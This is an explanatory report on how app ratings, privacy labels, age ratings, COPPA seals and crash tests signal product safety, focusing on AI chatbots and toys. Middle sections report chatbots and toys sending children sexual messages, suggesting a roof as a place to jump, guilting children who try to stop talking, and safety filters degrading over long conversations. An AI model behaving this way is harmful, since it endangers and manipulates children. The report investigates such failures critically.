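People who have downloaded an app can give it one to five stars, and the store shows the average and the number of ratings. Google gives recent ratings more weight, and Apple lets developers reset the average when they release a new version. The average mostly measures satisfaction, so a teenager who spends every evening with a chatbot that flatters him may well give it five stars.

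Sellers can also buy good reviews. The best evidence comes from Amazon rather than app stores. *Exploiting Social Media for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio) describes private Facebook groups and other sites where Amazon sellers buy reviews. Sellers of a wide range of products bought them, including some whose products had many reviews and high average ratings. Ratings and review counts rose after sellers bought reviews, but only for a short time.

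*The Market for Fake Reviews* found that manipulated ratings had a large effect on sales on Amazon. Sellers who buy reviews may also advertise more in the same week, so the study used a sudden, temporary change in Amazon's policy to separate the effect of the ratings from that of advertising. App developers have the same temptation to buy reviews, but the study doesn't show how many do.

A large number of ratings gives some protection against fake ones. If an app has 50 honest ratings that average 3.6 stars and its developer buys 50 five-star ratings, the average rises to 4.3. With 5,000 honest ratings, the same purchase would raise it only to 3.61.

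Honest ratings can drift upwards too. *Reputation Inflation* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2022) found that buyers' ratings of sellers became much more positive in five online marketplaces. In an online labour market, the share of workers with a perfect five-star rating grew from 33% to 85% in six years.

Some of the rise reflects better service. In *Reputation in the Long-Run*, an earlier paper on one marketplace, Filippas and Horton attribute at least 35 to 45% of the rise to raters applying lower standards. *Five-Star Rating?*, a summary from the journal's publisher, INFORMS, quotes Filippas as saying that the rise is "not because people are more satisfied", which goes further than that estimate.

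In the earlier paper's explanation, giving a bad score is unpleasant for the rater, perhaps because it leads to an awkward exchange with the worker, so people give five stars for adequate work. Once most raters do this, four stars looks like a complaint, and the next rater has to give five to say that the work was fine. Raters in the marketplace were candid while their feedback was private, and scores began to inflate when it suddenly became public. App users never meet the developer, so they probably feel less of this pressure.

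A parent may learn more from recent written reviews than from the average rating. After a chatbot gets a new model, most of its ratings may still be for the old one. Several new one-star reviews about sexual messages would be a useful warning even if the average were still 4.7.

### Privacy labels

Apple introduced privacy labels in December 2020, and Google followed with its Data Safety section in 2022. Apple's label covers 32 kinds of data, such as precise location, and six purposes, such as advertising by other companies. Developers must also declare what their partners collect through the app. Apple says it has not verified the answers.

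*Lalaine* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2022) checked Apple's privacy labels by running apps and recording what data they sent out. Of the 5,102 apps fully tested, 3,423 (67%) had labels that didn't match their behavior. Of these, 3,281 left out some data and its purposes, 1,628 gave a wrong purpose, and 677 listed only some of the purposes. Many apps had more than one kind of error.

The 67% error rate applies to the apps the researchers tested, not to the whole App Store. They chose those apps from a collection of 366,685, partly by looking for sensitive data and for labels that disagreed with the app's own privacy policy. If every untested app had an accurate label, the error rate for the collection would be 0.9%. The true rate is presumably much higher than that, but it could be far below 67%.

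Games and education apps often had faulty labels, which matters because many of their users are young. The labels commonly omitted the apps' collection of precise location or of an identifier for the device or user.

Many of these errors were probably accidental. Developers build apps partly from other companies' code, for example to show advertisements or count users, and may not know what that code collects. Xiao and colleagues read the instructions that 18 such companies gave developers for filling in the label, and found that 14 sets were wrong, incomplete or vague. Code from one company, Flurry, collected precise location through 76 apps, but Flurry didn't instruct developers to declare this.

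The evidence on Google's labels is less direct. *Unpacking Privacy Labels* (2023) compares them with developers' emails. The developer of a game with more than 100 million downloads wrote that its advertising code collected or shared data, but the game's label reported neither. Another developer had left one box unticked, so the form was unfinished. *PrivPRISM* (2026) cites an analysis of app code that attributes errors in the labels to Google's abstract definitions and a lack of tools for finding out what an app collects.

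Several larger studies compare labels with privacy policies, which is a weaker test because the policy may be the document that is wrong. *The Overview of Privacy Labels and their Compatibility with Privacy Policies* (2023) found that 89% of Google Play apps had inconsistent labels on the sharing of location data, meaning that the label disclosed something the policy didn't mention. It also found that 10,420 developers, 68% of those it examined, used duplicate labels for different apps. Some of these apps may handle data the same way, but one developer used only two different labels for more than nine apps in six genres.

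*Disclosure Divergence* (2026) reviews earlier research that often found the reverse mismatch in Apple's store, where privacy policies described more data collection than the labels did. It also cites a comparison of the same apps in both stores, which found that their labels frequently disagreed. The stores use different forms, and the two versions of an app may also differ, which could explain the disagreements, but a shopper who looked at only one store would not know about them.

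*Honesty is the Best Policy* (2023) cites research in which labels that disclosed sensitive data reduced demand for an app. Developers can therefore lose customers by being honest, which makes an admission on a label easier to believe than an omission. Suppose half of all apps collect location data, 40% of those leave it off the label, and no other app lists it by mistake. Every app that lists location data then collects it, but so do 29% of the apps that don't list it. In practice, some developers list data they don't collect, so admissions aren't perfectly reliable either.

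### How an app gets its age rating

Apple calculates an app's age rating from a questionnaire in which the developer states what kinds of content the app contains and how often each appears. The iPhone's parental controls use this rating, so one that is too low can let a child install an app the phone would otherwise block.

In 2025 Apple dropped its 12+ and 17+ ratings, and the scale now runs 4+, 9+, 13+, 16+ and 18+. MacRumors (2025) reported that Apple first re-rated every existing app from the answers its developer had already given. Developers then had until 31 January 2026 to answer new questions on subjects such as medical content and parental controls, after which Apple would block updates to an app until its developer answered them. 9to5Mac reported that Apple had told developers to take AI assistants and chatbots into account.

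AppleInsider noted that a developer can choose a higher age rating than the calculated one, but not a lower one. A higher rating excludes some customers, so a voluntary 18+ is more believable than a 4+.

The answers about frequency can make a large difference. These are some of the minimum ratings in Apple's *Age ratings values and definitions*:

| Content | If infrequent | If frequent |
|---|---|---|
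| Profanity or crude humour | 9+ | 13+ |
| Mature or suggestive themes | 9+ | 16+ |
| Medical or treatment information | 13+ | 16+ |
| Sexual content or nudity, not explicit | 13+ | 18+ |
| Realistic violence | 13+ | 18+ |

A chatbot's content depends on what people ask it, so its developer has to estimate how often suggestive themes will come up, whereas the developer of an ordinary game can count the violent scenes. The estimate alone could determine whether the chatbot is rated 9+ or 16+.

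Apple's categories also don't cover how an app responds to a suicidal user, so the failures alleged in the Raine lawsuit would not by themselves change a rating. The messaging and chat category covers only conversations between users.

Google says that the ratings in its store come from the International Age Rating Coalition, whose system also starts from a questionnaire for developers.

In November 2026 Apple added a question about dating and relationships, which covers virtual companions that engage users in sexual or romantic content. If a developer answers yes, the app is rated at least 18+, however rare the content is. Tech Times UK's *Apple Cracks Down on AI Girlfriends and Boyfriends With Shock 18+ Rule* (2026) reports that developers could start answering on 16 November and have until 12 January 2027. Some companion apps may therefore still have a lower rating in early December. The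 question should raise the ratings of apps whose developers had underestimated how often such content appears, but not of apps whose developers lie in their answers.

### When the rating didn't match the app

The Tech Transparency Project, an American watchdog, has tested "nudify" apps, which use AI to turn a photo of a clothed person into a nude image. Apple's and Google's app stores ban these apps even for adults, but in January 2026 the group found more than 100 of them across the two stores. One, DreamFace, had an age rating of 9+ in Apple's store and 13+ in Google's, according to Engadget's *Apple and Google reportedly still offer dozens of AI ‘nudify’ apps*.

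For a follow-up report, *Dangerous by Design*, the Tech Transparency Project searched both stores for terms such as "undress" and "face swap" and tested the first ten results for each. It found that 18 of 46 apps in Apple's store and 20 of 49 in Google's could show women nude or barely dressed. The investigation as a whole found 31 nudify apps rated as suitable for minors. FaceTool, which could put a clothed woman's face on a topless body, was rated for all ages in Google's store. Because the researchers were looking for offenders, their results don't show how often age ratings are wrong in general. Measuring that would require testing a random sample of apps.

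Age ratings for Grok, xAI's chatbot, have lagged behind the evidence against it. In 2025 the app had a 12+ rating at Apple while it offered a companion called Ani, which the journalist Casey Newton found very willing to describe virtual sex, according to 9to5Mac. By January 2026 the ratings were 13+ at Apple and Teen at Google. That month Common Sense Media (2026) published a test of Grok with accounts for ages 13 to 17 and judged the overall risk "Unacceptable". Protect Young Eyes' *Grok App Review*, a guide for parents, lists the app as 16+ at Apple and Teen at Google, which suggests that only Apple's rating has gone up since. If Grok still has a companion like Ani in January 2027, Apple's new rule would require an 18+ rating.

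Character.AI, a companion service with millions of users, announced in 2025 that it would ban users under 18. It had faced several lawsuits, including one from the mother of a 14-year-old who had killed himself. A company's own ban can reach further than an app store's rating because it can also cover the website. But The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) found that some of the banned users went looking for services with fewer restrictions. Dozens of small chatbot sites have appeared since the larger companies tightened their rules, and people who open them in a browser don't see an app store rating.

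Even a correct age rating may not keep children out. Talkie, a companion app from the Chinese company MiniMax, had an estimated 11 million monthly users in October 2026. In November, ABC News and the Bureau reported that its characters had sent children sexual and abusive messages. Both app stores rated it 18+, but users could state their own age when they signed up, according to ChinaTechNews' *Apple Removes AI Chatbot Talkie App Globally Over Alleged Inappropriate Messages* (2026). Talkie's own minimum age was 14 or 16, depending on the country.

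Reports conflict on Talkie's rating in Google's app store. The Tech Transparency Project had earlier found it rated 13+, and Kowalski (2026), in *Apple Pulls Talkie From the App Store*, reported that the American listing still showed Teen on 28 November. The rating may have differed between countries. If so, American parents saw a much milder rating than parents elsewhere.

### What the stores gain and lose

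Apple and Google take up to 30% of what people spend inside many apps, as Android Authority noted in its report on nudify apps. The apps in the Tech Transparency Project's second investigation had made more than $122 million over their lifetimes, so the stores' share could have been about $37 million. Apple also sold the ads that put nudify apps at the top of three of the searches.

The commission is a weak explanation for bad ratings, because these sums are tiny for companies of this size and both would lose far more if parents stopped trusting their phones. A better explanation may be that thorough checks cost money and delay every developer's updates, while most of the harm from an app the checks miss falls on its users and the people in their photos.

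The stores do reject many apps. Apple's *Siri AI is now open to all developers*, a developer news page, reports that the company kept out more than 150,000 apps with safety issues in the previous year and closed more than 193,000 developer accounts for fraud and abuse. These figures don't show how many bad apps got through. Apple says some developers hide harmful features until after approval, so even a careful review before launch would miss some of those features.

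App stores may prefer to settle disputes with well-known apps privately. After complaints in January 2026, Apple decided that X and Grok had broken its content rules. It demanded a plan for better moderation, rejected xAI's first fix and threatened to remove Grok, according to a letter described in MacRumors' *Apple Threatened to Pull Grok From App Store Over Sexualized Images* (2026). The public learned of the threat only months later, and until then a parent looking at Grok's page would have seen an age rating but no sign of the dispute.

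The threat may have worked, because Grok refused to undress women when the Tech Transparency Project tested it for the second investigation. But Uncensored AI, a separate app with a 16+ rating, used Grok's image generator and produced a topless picture. Its developer said he hadn't known this was possible, and he tightened the settings and raised the rating to 18+.

A store can punish a developer far more severely than a privacy seal programme could. A website that lost TRUSTe's seal could carry on without the logo, but an app that Apple removes loses its main route to iPhone users. Stores are weaker at finding offenders. Apple removed 15 nudify apps and Google removed seven after outsiders pointed them out. According to Prokerala's *Apple removes AI chatbot Talkie from App Store over sexual content concerns* (2026), Apple took Talkie down worldwide after reporters asked for comment, while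 the app was still available on Google's store that week.

An app's removal from the store is a strong warning to shoppers, but its presence there is only weak evidence that it is safe. Removal also doesn't delete the app from phones that already have it, so parents who heard the news about Talkie would still have had to check their child's phone.

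## Safety labels on children's apps and toys

Apple and Google mostly rely on developers to report what their apps do with data. In the United States, the maker of a children's app or toy can also pay a private body to check its data practices, under a scheme that dates from the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 (COPPA). This certification carries legal weight that general privacy seals for websites lacked. The maker of at least one talking AI toy now cites its certification when people question the toy's safety.

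### How a safe harbour programme works

COPPA covers websites and online services aimed at children under 13, and general-audience services that knowingly collect their data. A company must tell parents what it does with children's personal information and get a parent's verifiable consent before collecting it. Personal information includes contact details, voice recordings and precise location. Since 2013 the definition has also included persistent identifiers, codes that let a company recognise the same device over time and across services. A company can use these codes without consent for internal purposes such as security, but not to build an advertising profile of a child.

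A safe harbour programme is a privately run certification that the FTC accepts as a way of complying with this law. To get approval, a programme needs guidelines that protect children at least as well as the FTC's own rule. The law firm Mintz lists the other conditions in *FTC Approves Another COPPA Safe Harbor Program* (2014): a comprehensive review of every member at least once a year, effective discipline, and a way to resolve consumers' complaints. Some programmes do more than the minimum. The Entertainment Software Rating Board, best known for its age ratings of video games, describes twice-yearly reviews and random spot checks in *Kids Seal Certified Products*.

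The FTC asks for public comments before it approves a COPPA safe harbor programme. When kidSAFE applied, some commenters doubted that it could make its members obey the rules, according to Winston & Strawn's *FTC Approves Sixth COPPA Safe Harbor Program*. kidSAFE changed its programme to address these and other concerns, and the FTC approved it in 2014.

Members pay fees, and in return the law treats them as complying with COPPA as long as they follow the programme's guidelines. If something goes wrong, a member will usually face the programme's own discipline instead of a formal FTC investigation. A company may therefore find certification worth buying even if no parent looks at the seal.

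A lenient programme offers the same legal protection as a strict one, probably with less work for the member, so programmes have a reason to be lenient. The FTC can counter this by withdrawing its approval from a lenient programme, which would then lose its main selling point, the legal protection. That is a much bigger threat than a payment like the $200,000 TRUSTe made over its missed reviews, if programmes expect the FTC to carry it out.

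### What certified apps sent over the network

The best test of these programmes is *Won't Somebody Think of the Children?* (Reyes, Wijesekera and colleagues, 2018), a study of 5,855 popular free Android apps from the families section of Google's store. The apps' developers had all promised to comply with COPPA.

The researchers modified Android to record each time an app read sensitive data, and they routed the phone's internet traffic through a tool that could read most encrypted messages. A program tapped and swiped at random in each app for ten minutes, and the researchers then searched the outgoing traffic for the phone's location, its owner's email address and various identifiers. Eight phones could test about 1,000 apps a day.

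Random tapping works as a test of parental consent because a program that can't read the screen can't give consent on a parent's behalf. If the program can get an app to send a child's location to an advertiser, a four-year-old can too. Of the apps that sent personal information, 87% had at least one version that did so within 25 seconds of opening, before the program had touched the screen.

Reyes and colleagues concluded that roughly 57% of the apps were potentially violating COPPA. The only behaviour they called a clear violation was sharing location or contact information without consent, which they found in 4.8% of the apps. Most of the other suspected violations involved identifiers or weak security. Some of those may have been legal, because outsiders can't see whether an advertising company uses an identifier to profile a child or just to show an advertisement. However, the program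 missed 39% of the screens that a human tester found, so the apps probably sent more data than the study recorded.

The researchers also looked for apps certified by the seven safe harbour programmes of the time. Only kidSAFE and the Children's Advertising Review Unit (CARU) published lists of members, so the researchers searched the web for seals and for mentions in privacy policies. They found 237 certified apps.

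| What the app did | All 5,855 apps | 237 certified apps |
|---|---|---|
| Sent location or contact information without consent | 4.8% | 10.1% |
| Sent GPS coordinates | 3.1% | 3.4% |
| Sent an email address | 1.8% | 1.7% |
| Sent the address or name of the Wi-Fi router, which can reveal location | 3.0% | 6.3% |
| Sent identifiers to a company whose terms ban use in children's apps | 18.8% | 32.9% |
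| Sent identifiers or other personal data without standard encryption | 40.0% | 32.5% |

The first row looks bad for the programmes, but it depends heavily on one of them, TRUSTe, which had certified 10 of the 24 offending apps. All the TRUSTe apps in the study came from seven companies. Without TRUSTe's apps, the rate for certified apps falls from 10.1% to 6.6%, close enough to 4.8% that chance could explain the difference. One careless developer can also distort the figure for all apps. TinyLab, for example, made 81 of the 184 apps that sent GPS coordinates.

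The fifth row also needs careful reading. 29 of the certified apps sent identifiers to Crashlytics, a Google service that developers use to find out why an app crashed. That broke the service's terms, but it isn't the same as tracking a child across the internet to sell advertisements. In the last row, the certified apps did somewhat better than the rest.

Certified apps might do badly in such a comparison because the companies that pay for certification are likely to be the ones that handle a lot of data. A colouring app that collects nothing has little need for legal protection. The programmes may therefore have improved their members' apps and still left them no better than average. That improvement would partly reassure the FTC, but a parent wants to know whether an app with the seal is safer than one without it. On this evidence, apps with the seal were no safer, at least among free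 Android apps in 2018.

### Aristotle and the 2025 rule

In 2021 the FTC announced that it had removed a programme for the first time in the scheme's two decades. Aristotle International ran the programme, and the FTC had approved it in 2012. Early in 2021 the FTC warned Aristotle that it might not be monitoring its members closely enough, and found the reply inadequate. Staff then said they would recommend revoking the approval. Aristotle withdrew on 1 June, and its members lost their favourable legal treatment.

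Samuel Levine, who then ran the FTC's consumer protection bureau, saw a "clear conflict of interest" in programmes funded by the companies they police. Every safe harbour programme has that conflict, so it can't fully explain why Aristotle was the one to go. The announcement did not name any member that had mistreated children's data.

An outsider would have had trouble spotting the problem. In their 2018 study, Reyes and colleagues found only one free Android app certified by Aristotle, and it showed none of the behaviours they counted for each programme. PRIVO, a rival programme, welcomed Aristotle's removal and argued that "Not All Safe Harbors are Equal". PRIVO may be right, but it sells the same service, and its executives were then lobbying in Washington to keep safe harbours in any future version of the law. Of the 57 PRIVO-certified apps in the study, seven sent location or contact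 information.

The FTC's 2025 amendments to its COPPA rule require programmes to publish lists of their members and give the agency more information about how they operate, including the complaints they receive. With full lists, researchers could repeat the 2018 comparison on a proper sample instead of one assembled from web searches. Parents still can't see which companies applied and failed, and the lists don't show how thoroughly a programme tested each product.

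### Miko's seal and what its robots said

Miko makes small robots that talk with children aged 5 to 10. Its products have been in the kidSAFE programme since 2020, and the company says it is "kidSAFE+ COPPA certified". They are the clearest example of AI toys that carry a seal and that outsiders have tested repeatedly.

The U.S. PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group that surveys the toy market every year, included the Miko 3 robot among four AI toys in *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025). The robot explained where to look for matches and plastic bags even when the child's age was set to 5, according to Gamepressure's *These AI chatbots found in toys are ready to teach kids*. PIRG also found that the robot sometimes expressed disappointment, and even shook, when a user wanted to stop. Parents could set time limits for the companion phone app but not for the robot.

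In January 2026, Common Sense Media's *AI Toys* (2026) rated the overall risk of AI toys "Unacceptable" after tests of Miko 3, Grem and Bondu. Education Week's *'Dangerous, Manipulative Tendencies'* (2026) reported that when a tester posing as a child asked Miko 3 for a good place to jump from, it suggested "Your roof or a window" and added a warning to be safe. About 27% of the responses in these tests weren't appropriate for children. The share at home is probably lower, because testers ask about jumping off things far more often than most children do.

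None of these answers shows that kidSAFE broke a promise about privacy. COPPA covers what happens to a child's data and has no test for what a toy may say. A company could therefore get consent from every parent, encrypt every recording and still sell a robot that gives unsafe answers, such as recommending the roof.

kidSAFE's other checks are harder to determine. kidSAFE's *Miko 3 and Miko Mini Robots*, the membership page for the products, confirms that Miko may display the seals shown, but visitors have to click on each seal to see its standards. On the page for Ais, another AI companion for children, kidSAFE writes that it has "independently reviewed, certified, and/or listed" the product to meet "certain standards of online safety and/or privacy". That description could apply to a product that kidSAFE had only listed, and only for privacy, or to one whose conversations it had tested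 at length.

The same pages also carry descriptions that sound like advertising. kidSAFE's *MiAi Chatbot* describes a robot that joined in 2026 as offering "child safe, friendly conversation", just above the statement confirming the robot's right to the seal. A parent could easily conclude from the two together that kidSAFE had tested the conversation, but the page mentions no such test.

At least one reviewer has used the seal in this broader way. *Miko Mini robot review*, on the British parenting website Mumsnet, answers the question "Is the Miko Mini safe?" by first citing encryption, the lack of advertisements and the kidSAFE+ COPPA certification, then describing the content as safe and age-appropriate. The first three provide very little evidence about the content.

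### A failure closer to the seal's subject

In February 2026, staff of two US senators, Marsha Blackburn and Richard Blumenthal, made a discovery that bears more directly on a privacy certification. They recorded the network traffic of a Miko 3 toy and found that anyone could download what appeared to be all of its spoken replies. The files covered thousands, perhaps tens of thousands, of conversations with children going back to December 2025, according to a letter to the company from the Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn (2026). Many files included children's names, and Miko took the files down after it received the letter, according to *Blumenthal & Blackburn Demand Answers from Toy Maker for Exposing Sensitive Data*, from the Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal.

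Miko tells customers that it stores no voice recordings. This may be literally true of the children's voices, since the exposed files contained only the robot's. But when a robot answers a child by name and repeats the child's question, its replies still reveal much of what the child said.

COPPA requires reasonable protection for information that a company collects from children, so a COPPA certifier might be expected to look for this sort of fault. In their letter, the senators called it a basic security lapse but didn't accuse Miko of breaking COPPA. Miko had cited its kidSAFE certification when they asked about compliance with the law, and they now asked what testing kidSAFE had done on the robots beforehand. kidSAFE's membership page for the robots doesn't include this information.

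Even a good yearly review by kidSAFE could miss a fault like this one. If the files were exposed for ten weeks, a check on one random day of the year would have had about a one in five chance of falling in that period, and the reviewer would still have had to look in the right place. Frequent automated scans would work better. The senators' staff needed only one robot and a recording of its traffic, so cost is a poor reason not to run such scans.

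### The toys of late 2026

PIRG tested seven chatbot toys for its next report, in November 2026. The results varied enormously, according to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026). The GoLabs AI Panda listed ten places to look for knives and explained how to light a match. Alilo's plastic bunny, sold for children as young as 3, gave sexually explicit advice for the second year running. Both toys' safety filters became less reliable as the conversation went on, a weakness OpenAI had described in ChatGPT the year before.

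Alilo promised a "rigorous and detailed review" after the first tests, but PIRG judged that any changes the company made were not enough. FoloToy did better with its Kumma teddy bear. It suspended sales in 2025 after PIRG found that the bear would talk at length about sex, and in 2026 the bear cut off such conversations, even long ones.

Two other toys, Curio's Grok rocket and Ropet's robotic pet, did badly on privacy. Both listened to nearby conversations whenever they were on. The pet also took unexpected photographs of a researcher, some in a mode that was supposed to prevent this. After PIRG's 2025 tests, Curio had said it was "actively working with our team to address any concerns", in a statement quoted in NewsNation's *Advocacy groups urge parents to avoid AI toys this holiday season*.

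Miko 3 had become less likely to protest when a researcher ended a conversation, and parents could now turn the chatbot off completely. Miko drew on these improvements in a statement reported in *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns* (Giella, 2026). The company said that Miko beat leading general-purpose AI models on its internal child-safety benchmarks, that it was kidSAFE+ COPPA certified, and that PIRG's report had named it as the platform with the most consistent safety guardrails.

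These claims differ in how useful they are to a parent. Miko ran the first test itself and compared its robot with models that weren't designed for five-year-olds, so its robot could be expected to do better. At least the COPPA part of the certification is about privacy. PIRG's finding is much better evidence, because PIRG chose the questions and had no reason to favor the company. But it compares Miko with only a handful of other toys, two of which gave testers explicit sexual advice, so Miko could be the most consistent of them without being safe. R.J. Cross, who led PIRG's research, told Giella that putting AI in children's products doesn't make sense.

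These tests can't show whether toys with seals are safer in general, because there are too few of them and because Miko made its changes after two rounds of published criticism and questions from the Senate. Given what PIRG and the senators had complained about, the criticism seems more likely than the seal to have caused the changes.

The certification didn't keep Miko on sale at Amazon either. By 3 December the retailer had removed toys from eight brands, including Miko, Curio and Alilo, according to the advocacy group Fairplay. Amazon said sellers of AI toys needed its approval in advance and had to meet extra safety and privacy requirements. Walmart said it blocks AI toys for children that don't meet its certification requirements. Depending on what these requirements are, they could make a seal far more valuable to toymakers than demand from parents ever did, and give toymakers more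 reason to look for one that is easy to get.

Some chatbot toys will soon be illegal to sell in California and New York, even if they carry safety seals. California's four-year ban on certain chatbot toys for children under 16 begins on 1 January 2027. New York's five-year ban, which covers toys for children 12 and under, begins on 22 February 2027.

### Proposals for clearer labels

Listings for AI toys can give conflicting ages. In November 2026, more than 150 child safety groups and experts wrote to Amazon and eBay after finding over 50 AI toys on Amazon's American site. Many of the listings promoted a toy for children as young as 3 but gave an age setting of 16 to 18 on the same page. One plush bunny advertised for children as young as 3 could connect to ChatGPT, whose terms set a minimum age of 13. The groups wanted such toys taken off sale until independent tests showed they were safe.

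The World Economic Forum's *AI Labelling System* proposes that every AI product for children carry a label on the box, with a QR code leading to an online version. The label, modelled on nutrition labels for food, would give parents and children a brief description of how the AI works and what options they have, without a pass or fail rating.

A label of this kind could have warned parents about the toys that listen whenever they are switched on, because that is a fixed feature a maker can easily state. It is less suited to dangerous answers such as the panda's list of knives, because how often a toy gives them depends on what the child asks, how long they have been talking and which model the maker is using at the time. The sugar in a biscuit is easier to label because it varies little from one biscuit to the next. The online version of the label could keep up with changes to a toy if the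 maker updates it. Companies are encouraged but not required to use the label, and they would presumably fill it in themselves, as app developers do with privacy labels.

CARU runs one of the safe harbour programmes. In October 2025 its parent organisation, BBB National Programs (2025), published a Generative AI & Kids Risk Matrix after 15 months of work with companies in toys, games, food and streaming. The matrix starts from the risks to children and goes well beyond COPPA, covering harmful content, manipulation, and harm to children's mental health and development as well as privacy. For each risk, it gives examples and practical steps for companies.

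The matrix is guidance, so no toy can pass or fail it, and the companies that helped write it would have to meet any standard based on it. CARU has since opened the group to researchers and academics and named chatbots and companions as its next concern. To turn the matrix into a certification, CARU would have to decide how many bad answers a toy may give, how long the test conversations should be, and who repeats the test after an update. If the certification shares a name with CARU's privacy programme, the seal would also need to show which of the two a product has passed.

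## Crash-test ratings for cars

Common Sense Media named crash tests as its model when it launched the Youth AI Safety Institute in May 2026. It argued that independent crash-test ratings show consumers whether cars are safe, give automakers a clear standard to meet, and contribute to better designs. Researchers can compare the ratings with decades of road-death records, which makes them easier to check than a privacy seal or an app's age rating. But carmakers have sometimes strengthened the part of the car that testers measured and left the rest much weaker.

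### How three programmes rate cars

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) set up its New Car Assessment Program in 1978. Each year it picks models that it expects to sell well or that have a new structure or better safety equipment, and buys them from dealerships. It chose 37 vehicles for 2025 and expected its ratings, including earlier results for models that had not changed much, to cover about 87% of new vehicles.

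In the frontal test, a car hits a fixed barrier across its full width at 35 mph. NHTSA converts the dummies' readings into probabilities of injury, combines them with results from side and rollover tests, and compares the total with the average for all vehicles. Five stars mean a much lower risk than average. Overall stars are comparable only between vehicles of the same class that weigh within 250 pounds of each other, because hitting a fixed barrier imitates a crash with a car of the same weight and doesn't show what happens when a small car hits a large pickup.

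The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) started crash tests in 1995 to push carmakers beyond the government's requirements. Insurers and their associations fund it entirely, according to IIHS's *Member groups*. IIHS buys cars from dealers, but a carmaker that requests an extra test reimburses it for the vehicle, according to *About our tests*. In its moderate overlap test, 40% of the car's width hits a barrier at 40 mph, which strains the structure more than a full-width crash. Engineers measure how far the structure has pushed into the cabin, read the dummy's sensors and study how the dummy moved. They put greasepaint on its head and knees to see what it hit, since something that narrowly missed the dummy could injure a taller person. IIHS rates the car good, acceptable, marginal or poor.

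European governments, motoring clubs, consumer organisations and insurance bodies support Euro NCAP, the European programme. Each member sponsors at least one test a year, and makers often pay for tests of their own models. This is partly an issuer-pays arrangement, but a maker can't avoid a rating by refusing to pay, because a member can nominate any model on sale. A maker that pays can't choose a specially equipped car either. Under Euro NCAP's *Vehicle Selection, Specification, Testing and Retesting (VSSTR) Protocol* (2017), the choice of version didn't depend on the sponsor, and the basic rating counted only safety equipment standard across the range.

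The three programmes raise their requirements at very different speeds. Euro NCAP updates its requirements every three years, according to its *Car safety testing*. IIHS drops or toughens tests when they no longer distinguish between vehicles, and it dropped its roof strength test in 2022 because virtually every vehicle was rated good. It also tightens the rules for its annual awards. When it added back-seat protection to them in 2025, the number of winners fell from 71 to 48, according to Autobody News' *Tougher IIHS Criteria Slash 2025 Safety Award Winners*. By March 2026, 63 vehicles had met still tougher rules, but none was a minivan, according to IIHS (2026).

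The US government last made a major upgrade to its five-star crash ratings for 2011 models. NHTSA's *New Car Assessment Program (NCAP) Notice* (2025) postponed new pedestrian and crash-avoidance assessments by a year after the car industry asked for more time. The National Consumers League's *NHTSA Delays Updates to the Five-Star Safety Rating Program* called the stars "a mere participation trophy", since nearly all manufacturers earn four or five. NHTSA released its first pedestrian results in September 2026, and 102 models from ten makers passed, according to its *Trump's Transportation Department Releases First-Ever Pedestrian Safety Test Results*.

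### Ratings and deaths on the road

The strongest evidence comes from side crashes. Using a decade of crash data, IIHS found that drivers of cars rated good in its original side test were 70% less likely to die in a left-side crash than drivers of cars rated poor. The risk was 64% lower in cars rated acceptable and 49% lower in those rated marginal, so the largest difference was between poor and marginal. According to Work Truck's *Vehicles With Good Side-Impact Safety Ratings Reduce Driver Risk* (2011), the study included only vehicles with side airbags and adjusted for factors including drivers' age and sex.

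The effect was smaller for the small overlap test, in which only 25% of the car's width hits the barrier. IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023) reports a study of driver deaths per police-reported frontal crash from 2012 to 2020, adjusted for the driver and the vehicle's type and weight. A good rating was associated with a 12% lower risk of death than a poor rating, an acceptable rating with an 11% lower risk, and a marginal rating with a 5% lower risk, which could be due to chance.

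Those figures cover all frontal crashes, because federal records don't identify small overlap crashes. If small overlap crashes caused a quarter of the deaths, and the rating made no difference in other crashes, a 12% drop overall would mean a drop of nearly half in the crashes the test imitates. The quarter is a rough assumption, based on an earlier study of serious and fatal injuries in cars that had done well in the moderate overlap test.

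Estimates of how well the moderate overlap test predicts driver deaths vary widely. IIHS tells buyers that a driver in a car rated good is 46% less likely to die in a head-on crash with a similar vehicle than a driver in one rated poor. An earlier IIHS study put the reduction in the odds of death at 74%, with a margin of error from 28% to 91%. When the study included other kinds of crash, the figure fell to 34% and could have been due to chance.

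Schumacher, Teoh and Nolan (2026), in *Lives saved through the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety’s crashworthiness ratings program*, estimate the total benefit of the tests. They first compare death rates per registered vehicle:

effectiveness = 1 − (death rate in cars rated good ÷ death rate in cars with lower ratings)

They then estimate how many more people would have died if the share of cars rated good had never risen:

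lives saved in a year = deaths × effectiveness × (share good now − share good at the start) ÷ (1 − effectiveness × share good now)

If 1,000 people die in a year, effectiveness is 20%, and the share of cars rated good has risen from 10% to 60%, the formula gives 1,000 × 0.2 × 0.5 ÷ 0.88, or about 114 lives saved. Schumacher and colleagues add up the results for five tests and estimate that 48,352 lives were saved from 1999 to 2024.

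Drivers' behavior may explain some of the estimated benefit. People in cars with lower ratings were less likely to wear seat belts. When the researchers analyzed belted and unbelted people separately, the estimate fell from 52,937 to 48,352, partly because this analysis left out deaths where belt use was unknown. They didn't adjust for age, sex or vehicle weight, but most of their results were close to those of earlier studies that did.

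The researchers all work for IIHS, which has an interest in showing that its tests save lives. A 2024 NHTSA report gives no separate count of lives saved by any testing programme, except for the early years of NHTSA's own, because it had already counted the improvements under technologies and regulations. The two approaches are partly compatible, because if a maker fits airbags to get a better rating, both the airbags and the rating help to save lives. But it is hard to tell how often makers would have fitted them without the ratings.

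### The side that IIHS didn't test

By 2012 virtually all cars did well in the moderate overlap test, but people were still dying in frontal crashes. IIHS introduced the small overlap test because small overlap crashes largely miss the strongest part of a car's front. At first it tested only the driver's side. Of the first 11 cars tested, all midsize luxury or near-luxury models, two were rated good, one acceptable, four marginal and four poor, according to Claims Journal (2012). The Mercedes-Benz C-Class and the Audi A4 were among those rated poor.

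The result seems to have helped sell the Volvo S60, one of the two cars rated good. Cicchino (2012), in *Survey of Volvo Dealers about Effects of Small Overlap Frontal Crash Test*, reports that 158 dealers sold 267 S60s in the week before the announcement and 376 in the week after, a rise of 41%. That overstates the effect, because sales were weak in the week before. At 156 of these dealers, sales in the week after the announcement were only 16% higher than in the second week before it. Total Volvo sales fell by 10% over the same period, so the S60 gained on the company's other models.

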